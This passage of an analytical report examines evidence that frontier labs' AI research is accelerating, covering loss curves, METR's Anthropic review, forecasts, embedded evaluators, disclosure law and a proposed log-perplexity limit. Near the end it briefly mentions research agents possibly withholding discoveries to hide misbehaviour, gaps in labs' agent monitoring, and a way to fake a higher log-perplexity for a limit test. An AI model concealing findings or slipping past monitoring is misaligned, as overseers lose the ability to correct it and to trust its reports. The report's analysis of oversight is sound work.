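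It is also unclear whether the published figures correct for a change of *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o in 2024. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a file into 300 tokens and the new one into 270. A model with an average log-perplexity of 0.91 per old token has a total of 273 for the file. An equally good model using the new tokens has the same total but an average of 1.01, so it looks worse. Failing to correct for this could have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the plateau look flatter than it was. It could not have caused the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

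OpenAI also admits that its sample of code is small. The small size matters less for comparing models, because all of them were tested on the same sample, but the sample may still favor models with one particular change in training. Raschka lists the amount of code in the training data among the boring decisions that can improve pretraining. If OpenAI raised that amount in 2026, its models would have become better at predicting code without improving equally at everything else.

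Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but accepts that it is possible. The shape is unlikely to be purely an artefact, since OpenAI's models were solving famous mathematics problems in the same months that their log-perplexity fell. The size of the change is much less certain than its direction.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and it also falls over time. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool and is eager to work on shared measures, but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a limit on it would encourage companies to rely more on that stage of training. It also doesn't reflect time spent thinking, since OpenAI found that letting a model reason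 step by step doesn't lower its log-perplexity.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A company can therefore make a great deal of progress while its loss stays flat, as OpenAI did between 2023 and 2025. Likewise, a sevenfold faster fall in loss doesn't mean that a company's models are becoming more capable seven times as fast.

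### A backlog of ordinary improvements

The simplest explanation for OpenAI's progress in 2026 is that the company had neglected pretraining and then caught up. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, calls this the "null hypothesis to beat". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. People in the field widely believe that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once it solved this, it could apply all the improvements it had saved up and use the extra chips it had bought in the meantime. About five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for another large training run of three or four months.

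The Chinchilla formula shows roughly how much compute the fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would have needed. The constant E in the formula is the loss that no amount of training can remove. If a company divides its compute optimally between model size and data, ten times as much compute cuts the rest of the loss to about 70% of what it was. Nobody outside OpenAI knows E for its code. If E is 0.4, the fall would have needed about 10 times GPT-4's compute, and if it is 0.6, about 75 times.

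OpenAI probably had that much compute. Ho and Whitfill estimated that its compute was growing about 3.7-fold a year, which would multiply it by almost 100 in 3.5 years. The formula comes from experiments on ordinary text and may not fit OpenAI's code very well. But if it is roughly right, more chips could explain the whole fall since GPT-4 without any new method, and the backlog would explain the timing.

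Better data and ordinary refinements would have reduced the compute OpenAI needed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on various combinations of the published training recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data made training 12 times as efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these give a 44-fold gain in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, so a two-year backlog of such improvements would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering of data may matter less for large models, and their models used at most about one two-millionth of GPT-4's compute.

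If the backlog explanation is right, the fall will slow once OpenAI has used up its saved improvements. It hadn't slowed by late November, since the internal model that Cotra and her colleagues left out of their fit was a further improvement on GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its AI.

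Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true rate was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on which models METR included and what it assumed about the difficulty of the tasks. Other reasonable choices, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the lowest would leave almost no acceleration to explain.

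METR's conclusion also rests heavily on the evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR could say where a redaction mattered, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check. Publishing the evidence might not settle the matter. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure what to make of it.

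Anthropic has incentives both to report rapid progress and to avoid reporting it. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to the Associated Press story by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and rapid progress might attract investors. But its safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as a warning threshold if AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July. Anthropic later told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

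### What could have sped Anthropic up

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

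A single large improvement could also look like a lasting acceleration. Claude Mythos belongs to a larger class of models than Claude Opus, and Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and the same pace before and after it. The scores of internal models make that interpretation much harder to defend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits quite well. If that fit is right, progress has sped up, but by less than METR's main estimate.

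Reinforcement learning may have sped up progress at Anthropic in 2025, as it did at OpenAI a year earlier. After the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the top score on the public index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such training, according to Epoch AI. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still running in late 2026, that this was really an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled. Each company may therefore have doubled its own pace once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning, rather than the whole field doubling its pace twice.

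Such a speed-up would be temporary. A company that uses little compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold fairly easily, but once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the company's total compute, it can grow only as fast as the total does.

Epoch's public scores are enough for a rough test of this idea. Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in February 2024, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 146.9 in September 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026). Anthropic's rate of improvement rose from about 13 points a year to about 24. This 1.9-fold increase matches METR's estimate. OpenAI went from 127.6 with GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to 150.3 with GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and by mid-November 2026 its GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly tied with Fable 5.2. OpenAI's rate rose from about 15 points a year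 to about 21, a 1.4-fold increase.

OpenAI had already moved to reasoning models in the earlier period, so a late start on reinforcement learning can't explain its increase, but its return to pretraining might. A late start could explain why Anthropic sped up more than OpenAI did, but probably not all of Anthropic's speedup. These calculations use only the first and last model in each period, and each score could be wrong by about three points, so they are only a check on the general picture.

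METR also got a figure of 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case their scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. Tuning is a problem for any index of this kind, because training models on tasks that resemble the tests raises their scores more than it raises their general ability. Nearly all the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI does best.

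### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than twofold. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment and didn't see the unredacted report.

Her first assumption is that a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Suppose compute grows at a rate c and efficiency at a rate m, so that capability grows at c + m. If capability starts growing twice as fast while compute grows as before, the growth of efficiency has to rise by a factor of:

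(c + 2m) / m = 2 + c/m

This is 3 if compute and efficiency had been contributing equally, and 2.5 if compute had been contributing half as much as efficiency. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

She then assumes that researchers and the compute for their experiments matter equally for finding improvements, and that neither can fully replace the other. In the standard formula for this, research output with fixed compute is proportional to the square root of labour, so making software improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

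Her last assumption is that ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She estimates that after several months the necessary labour uplift would be about 10, though she says it could be substantially more or less. An uplift of 10 means that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would get in each other's way.

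Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 12, but that figure comes from informal emoji polls, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers were wrong even about whether AI made them faster.

The result is also very sensitive to the starting figure. If progress has sped up by 1.4 times instead of 2, and compute and efficiency had been contributing equally, efficiency has to grow 1.8 times as fast and the labour uplift is about 3.2 before the allowance for harder ideas. That is close to the range of 1.5 to 3 that the better studies of researchers' productivity suggest. The weight given to compute matters just as much. If compute counts for two-thirds of research, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, the uplift is the cube of the efficiency speedup instead of the square, and it rises to between 8 and 27. An uplift of 27 is hard to believe, so if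 compute is that important, AI has probably caused less of the acceleration than METR guessed.

### Google DeepMind's steadier record

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, but the company credited this to using more compute and investing more.

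Google had access to the same published research as Anthropic and to a great deal of compute. If a publicly known technique had doubled the pace for everyone who used it, Google's index should have sped up too. Google's steady pace suggests that the cause of Anthropic's acceleration is specific to Anthropic. Perhaps its internal models are more useful for research, it was catching up after a slow period, or it is withholding a method. The companies may also differ less than they appear to, because their indexes aren't the same.

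A few weeks later, however, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Both statements could be true if AI had begun to help much more that autumn, or if it was helping the company release models more often without yet increasing annual progress. The measured index is better evidence than the interview, though it is older.

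### Counting discoveries

In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, METR's Cunningham and Rush (2026) examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate. Such records have a big advantage over benchmarks as evidence of acceleration, because a company can't easily tune a model to a discovery that nobody has made yet. But the number of discoveries also depends on how hard people are looking, and a new tool may produce a burst of easy finds that soon ends.

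The study came out in August, before the Navier–Stokes result, OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics has clearly sped up since then. AI research may not have sped up nearly as much, because mathematicians have a nearly perfect verifier, while AI researchers often have to wait for a training run. The discoveries that would help AI research most are better ways to train AI, and the leading companies publish few of those.

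### How forecasters read the evidence

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave it only even odds of arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

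The forecasters rely heavily on one company's figures. They have some reason to, because the result surprised people who had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics, he now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. Both views assume that AI research is similar enough to mathematics to advance as quickly.

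The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

Much of this disagreement is about whether the pace will keep rising or has only moved to a higher level. Cotra points out that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. A one-time catch-up in reinforcement learning or pretraining would instead speed up progress only for a while. Anthropic's scores on Epoch's index rose by about 22 points a year between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, and by about 27 a year between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. This apparent further acceleration is uncertain because the last interval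 is only five months long, so a three-point error in either score would change its rate by about seven points a year.

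## How can a real path be told from speculation, and what evidence would settle the question?

Forecasters who read the same evidence this differently could go on disagreeing for years unless they say in advance what would change their minds. Some claims about how AI could outpace people make that easy, and others make it impossible. Five tests help to tell them apart:

1. The claim names a mechanism, so that other people can follow each step from cause to effect.
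2. Somebody has shown that its parts work, at least at small scale.
3. It accounts for each bottleneck that could stop it.
4. It states sizes and dates.
5. It says what observation would refute it.

The design for the first nuclear reactor passed all five tests before anyone had built it. Physicists expected a neutron to split a uranium nucleus and release more neutrons, which would split more nuclei. Experiments in 1939 showed that fission releases extra neutrons. The main bottleneck was that impurities absorb neutrons, so Enrico Fermi's team built small piles of uranium and graphite and measured k, the number of neutrons in each generation for every one in the generation before. If k had stayed below 1 even with the purest materials, the design would have failed. An early pile gave 0.87 in 1941, and better materials had raised the figure slightly above 1 by the summer of 1942. Fermi calculated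 that the full-size pile would sustain a chain reaction at about its 57th layer, and it did so on 2 December 1942.

For AI research, the returns to research effort, r, have the same threshold of 1, but nobody has measured r nearly as well as Fermi measured k.

### Four claims

The claim that AI could set off a software intelligence explosion does fairly well. Economists can write its mechanism as an equation, and parts of it already work: AI agents can improve training methods when they have a score to aim at. In a worked example from Chan and colleagues, progress becomes ten times faster about 17 months after full automation. They also cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. A value of r below 1 would refute the claim.

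The weakness in Chan and colleagues' argument is its treatment of bottlenecks. They call the evidence on compute mixed, and they have no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs would hold research back. For tasks that are hard to automate, they rely on an economic model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes the limits set by the remaining tasks. Such a model can show that an explosion is possible, but not which tasks will remain or for how long.

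The claim that a superintelligence already exists in some laboratory usually fails every test, because it names no laboratory, method or date. People who believe it can also treat a lack of evidence as proof of good security. The claim becomes testable when it is specific, such as that in October 2026 Anthropic had a model that outdid the best experts in nearly all fields. METR's evaluators saw scores for unreleased models that month, and would probably have reported much more than a doubled pace if that were true.

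The claim is harder to check for a laboratory that no outsider has visited. But such a laboratory would still need chips, electricity and skilled people, and a very large data centre is hard to hide from satellites. Believers can reply that the laboratory found a method that needs very few chips. This reply adds a second unproven claim, and both would have to be true.

Byrnes's claim about an undiscovered brain-like method has a rough mechanism, a general learning algorithm like the one he attributes to the cortex, but nobody can yet write that algorithm down. The brain shows that such learning is possible, but no machine has demonstrated the important parts. To his credit, Byrnes estimates how much compute the method would need and how fast it would improve. He would be wrong if the first brain-like system needed a giant data centre and improved slowly for a decade, but nobody can test this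 until somebody finds the method.

The claim that AI can never do without human help is also a prediction, so it has to pass the same tests. One counterexample is enough to refute it, and the computer check of the Riemann proof is a counterexample for testing results, at least in mathematics. A narrower claim holds up much better, namely that AI won't run a whole AI research programme without people before the end of 2031, because research taste depends on feedback that arrives slowly. This claim has a mechanism, a date and some support from the agents' failure in the two shadow evaluations. It would be refuted if agents repeated the exercise with dozens of unpublished papers and the papers' authors accepted most of the results.

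### Why "you can't rule it out" isn't evidence

Nobody outside OpenAI can rule out that the company made an enormous breakthrough last month, or that its latest training run failed. Both stories are consistent with everything the public knows, so that consistency is no reason to favour either one. Someone who accepts the first because nobody can disprove it should, by the same reasoning, accept the second.

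"You can't rule it out" is a good reply to someone who has put the chance at zero, but it doesn't help anyone choose between one in ten and one in a million. People often use it to mean something more reasonable, that the stakes are high enough to justify looking. Chan and colleagues argue this openly, describing the evidence for an intelligence explosion as preliminary and urging governments to collect more because the consequences could be extreme. A person can agree with them and still think an explosion is unlikely.

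### How far one observation should move a belief

Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone gives a path a 10% chance of being real. They then observe something that is three times as likely if the path is real as it is if the path isn't. The odds start at 1 to 9, and Bayes' rule multiplies them by 3:

1/9 × 3 = 3/9 = 1/3

Odds of 1 to 3 are a probability of 25%, so the path is still probably not real, though the observation has made a large difference. Another independent observation of the same strength would raise the probability to 50%.

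Much of the public evidence isn't independent. METR's report, Cotra's estimate of a tenfold uplift and the AI Futures Project's new forecasts all depend heavily on what happened at Anthropic. Someone who started at 10% and tripled the odds for each of them would reach 75%, based largely on one observation.

Looking for evidence and failing to find it should also change the odds. If the evidence had a 60% chance of turning up when the path was real and a 20% chance when it wasn't, the chances of not finding it would be 40% and 80%. Not finding it would then halve the odds, and the 10% estimate would fall to about 5%. Forecasters who would raise their estimate if the evidence turned up should be willing to lower it if it doesn't.

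### No fire alarm

In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

Yudkowsky drew on this in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that people who see smoke already know there may be a fire, but worry about looking foolish if they react alone. An alarm removes the worry because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. He didn't expect any event to do the same for AGI. He thought each advance would look ambiguous, and respectable people would keep saying that AGI was decades away until it was very close.

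Yudkowsky added that even the people doing the work can be badly wrong about how close they are. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction in uranium at about 10%. Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI couldn't manage within two years. The panel went quiet, although its members had just said confidently that AGI was far off.

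These examples are one-sided, because experts have also been far too optimistic. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The essay is therefore a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, but it is more useful for judging how much a lack of public proof should count against a hidden route. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the public would see no proof if AI were a year from outpacing people by a hidden route, and a 100% chance if it weren't. Seeing no proof would then lower a 10% belief that AI is that close by such a route to only about 8%.

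People sometimes change their forecasts before there is a clear warning sign. Patel changed his because of progress in mathematics, which is only indirect evidence about AI research.

### Observations that would separate the two sides

The table below lists five observations on which the two sides' predictions differ. A fast path is one where AI progress keeps accelerating, or a new learning method makes a sudden difference, by the end of 2031. The doubling times use the example from Chan and colleagues, first with r at 1.39 and then at about 0.7.

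| What to observe | Prediction if there is a fast path | Prediction if there isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in software while compute stays fixed | Doublings of efficiency come sooner each time, after 4.5, 3.4 and then 2.6 months | Doublings take longer each time, 4.5, 5.5 and then 6.8 months |
| Research output without people | Agents keep making useful discoveries for months and do about as well as teams that include people | Agents soon run out of good ideas, and progress resumes when people join them |
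| Size of experiments needed as models grow | Small experiments continue to show which ideas will work in the largest models | Small experiments become misleading, so experiments have to grow with the models |
| Sample efficiency | A new method learns as much from a small fraction of the data, without needing far more compute | Data needs fall gradually, and mostly because companies use more compute |
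| Gap between internal and released models | The gap widens well beyond what a normal release delay would cause | The gap stays at roughly 10 to 15 points on Epoch's index, about seven months of recent progress |

The most direct test of a software intelligence explosion would be to measure progress on fixed compute. No leading company wants to stop buying chips, but one could set aside a fixed cluster for an automated research team and keep the team from borrowing other teams' ideas. Three doublings would take about 10.5 months if progress were accelerating and about 17 months if it were slowing, and the two cases would be hard to tell apart much earlier. In the accelerating case, progress would be ten times faster only six or seven months later, so the best evidence might arrive with little time left to act on it.

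A widening gap between internal and released models would be harder to interpret, because the ordinary reasons for holding a model back could widen it even if research had not sped up. The gap would be much stronger evidence of a speed-up if the company's internal models were also improving faster from one to the next.

Outsiders can test sample efficiency. In the BabyLM Challenge, a public contest held since 2023, researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear. A sudden leap in the results could be an early sign of a brain-like method. The contest wouldn't reveal a method that a company had found and kept secret, because the company wouldn't enter.

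### Experiments on the research process itself

Ho and Whitfill have proposed three kinds of experiment that would help settle the argument about r. One would measure how much of the progress in AI software has come from better data, by training models on controlled combinations of old and new methods and data. If most of the progress came from data, they would think an explosion less likely. Patel and Han have since run a similar experiment at very small scale and found that data contributed more than training recipes.

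Another experiment would assign compute budgets to groups of researchers at random and count the improvements each group found. This would separate the effect of more compute from the effect of more hiring, which past records can't do well because companies that buy more chips usually hire more people in the same year.

AI agents make such an experiment much easier to run, because a company can create as many identical researchers as it likes. It could quadruple the number of agents while keeping the chips for their experiments fixed. If only researchers mattered, output might rise as much as fourfold. If compute made up two-thirds of the research input and could only partly be replaced, as in one of Ho and Whitfill's cases, output would rise by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. If compute were a hard limit, output would hardly rise at all. A few dozen teams working for a few weeks might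 be enough to distinguish these results, although people may not divide up work the way agents do.

Ho and Whitfill also want to know how well algorithms that work in small training runs perform in large ones. Universities can afford the small runs, but a full-scale test needs as much compute as training a leading model. Only a handful of companies could run one, and they have good commercial reasons to keep the results secret.

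Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle everything, since researchers could still fit the results to a bad model of how research works. These experiments also wouldn't find an undiscovered method. They measure how quickly people and AI improve existing methods, and a completely different kind of learning algorithm might follow other rules.

### What to measure inside a company

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen indicators, including tests of AI on research tasks, staff surveys, records of how researchers spend their time, and a list of what AI systems are allowed to do without human approval. Companies could report some of these with data they already have.

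Compute efficiency is the measure most relevant to this question. It tracks how much less compute a company needs each year to reach the same score. If the company needs half as much as last year, efficiency has doubled. Ideally, a company would report this separately for training a model and for running it. Public estimates mostly lack the figure for running it.

The proposal also includes randomised comparisons of people working alone, AI working alone, and the two working together. If AI alone did as well as teams of people and AI across many kinds of research, people would no longer be adding much. Companies might not want to publish such a result, because it could alarm the public.

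Other indicators can show automation without measuring the research process itself. A company that was replacing researchers with agents would probably use more of its compute to run models internally, and spend more of its research budget on compute than on salaries. It might also employ fewer researchers, but it could cut jobs to save money too, so the proposal recommends using several indicators together.

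Compute efficiency and AI's share of the research, tracked together, could help distinguish the kinds of unknown means, though they would not reveal the method itself. If efficiency jumped while AI's share stayed level, the company would probably have found a better method by ordinary work. If both rose together for several quarters, automation would be the more likely cause.

The indicators would be less useful if governments received only industry-wide totals, which the proposal suggests to protect commercial secrets. People worried about a hidden lead most need to know if one company is pulling far ahead of the others, and that could happen without changing the totals much.

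Anthropic has begun to publish similar measures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports, among other things, how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. But companies choose which measures to publish and how to define them, so outsiders still need somebody to check them.

METR (2026) found a problem of this kind when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. Besides its doubts about the staff survey, METR thought Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. An indicator that measures only whether AI can replace researchers could stay at "no" throughout a large acceleration in research.

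### Outsiders inside the companies

Outside testers used to examine a model mainly in the last weeks before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company uses the model internally. No test of a finished model could have caught the attack on Hugging Face, for example. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

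In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. It compared them to examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Their agreements are limited in scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control, including during training and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation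 and cheating.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. The new arrangement does not match that offer. OpenAI says the arrangement fulfils its commitments under the White House Accord, in which AI companies agreed to establish safety standards, and Mowshowitz thinks that is plausible.

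For detecting a hidden lead, what an assessment covers matters as much as how much access the assessors get. Neither Apollo's project nor Transluce's examines how fast OpenAI's research is moving or whether OpenAI has a new learning method. Assessors who spend months at the company might hear about such a method anyway, but they might not be free to write about it. METR's report on Anthropic did address the pace of research, but METR found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they removed.

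Apollo has obtained the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, much as METR could point out where redactions mattered. These rights let readers tell whether an assessor looked and found nothing or wasn't allowed to look.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify specific claims by the developer. A useful claim for detecting a hidden lead might be "no internal model scores more than 15 points above our best released one on Epoch's index". A company would find it much harder to mislead people with that claim than with a general assurance. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if assessors lack resources or if companies ignore the findings when making decisions.

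Assessors also depend on the companies they assess. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon give METR access to models and the computing credits to use them. There may be no better arrangement at present, since nobody else has the models, but a company that disliked a report could provide less access or fewer credits.

An assessor will find it hardest to discover something that the company itself doesn't know. Agents now do a great deal of research, and one could find a useful method but not report it, either by accident or to hide misbehaviour. Companies monitor their agents, but the monitoring has gaps. In March, METR found weaknesses in part of Anthropic's monitoring. In October, it published results from a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee discovered several new vulnerabilities.

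### What the law makes companies disclose

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers' internal use of their own models more than most laws do. Large developers of leading models must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. They must also send the office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law protects employees who report such risks, and these reports may be the most likely way for a dangerous secret to come out.

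But SB 53 requires disclosures about catastrophic risk, so a company could obey it fully without revealing a better learning method or a fivefold speedup in its research, unless it judged that either created such a risk. The public also can't obtain the summaries through the state's open-records law. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has a similar purpose and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

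The European Union's AI Act deals mainly with models that a company has put on the market, and it exempts research and development before that point. According to one of its explanatory recitals, a developer's own model may also fall outside the rules if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others. It isn't clear whether that would include a model used internally to design the company's next product. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess severe risks throughout development, but signing is voluntary.

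Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper examined these American and European rules in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (January 2026) and found three problems. First, the rules don't make clear which internal systems they cover. Second, they rely on assessments at particular moments, while a company may change its internal models all the time. A company that updates its research agents every week, for example, could pass an assessment in March and be using something very different by May. Third, regulators know much less than the companies do, so they may not realise there is something to ask about.

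Chan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI research. They find that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover it or don't say which indicators companies should report. They want companies to report standard figures, which could include how each company divides its research spending between staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems that do research. Economists need that breakdown to estimate r. Governments could also require independent tests before a company uses a powerful model internally, not only before it sells access.

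Some company leaders support stronger rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Pachocki wants regulators to make companies publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's proposed principles for legislation, including embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

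Reporting rules like these could expose a withheld result and, if they covered research methods, a withheld method. They would work only in places that adopted them and for companies that regulators knew about. They also could not reveal a method that nobody has found.

### A shared limit on log-perplexity

When Pachocki published OpenAI's log-perplexity in November, he wrote that it would show competitors where the company stood, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He wants other developers to publish theirs too. He also proposed "common limits" based on log-perplexity and other measurements. Developers would agree not to go below a certain value until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. After reaching it, they would agree on the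 next limit.

Kaplan notes that researchers can use log-perplexity to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so a company could often tell that it was approaching a limit before reaching it. Log-perplexity also captures gains from better algorithms and data, which a limit on compute alone would miss.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that companies would first have to agree on the units. Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so an Anthropic model would seem closer to the limit than an equally good OpenAI model. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, and OpenAI staff quickly replied that such an adjustment was easy. Mowshowitz argues in *Don't Worry About the Vase* that the figures needn't be comparable at first, because the trend within each company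 matters most.

Deliberate cheating would be harder to prevent. Suppose a company tested a version of its model that gave each correct token only nine-tenths of its true probability and spread the rest over nonsense. The log-perplexity would rise by:

−ln(0.9) ≈ 0.105

A model at 0.68, inside the range where Pachocki expects new abilities, would then appear to be at about 0.785. The company could remove the change before using the model. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the more extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could be very capable. Davidmanheim thinks log-perplexity is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives. An assessor who could test the model directly would probably catch tricks this simple.

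Even an honest limit would leave much progress untouched because it would apply only to pretraining. Ivanov estimated how much, using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal log-perplexity, scores on Epoch's index rose 6.9 points a year. The best open models' scores rose 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the usual progress continued without better pretraining. The results were similar whether Ivanov measured log-perplexity on code, web pages or other text, which weakens the suspicion that OpenAI's use of its own code distorted its record.

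If closed models behave like open ones, a limit could at most halve the pace of progress, though Ivanov isn't sure that the estimate applies to the leading closed models. The slowdown would probably be smaller if, as Kaplan expects, companies came to rely more on reinforcement learning.

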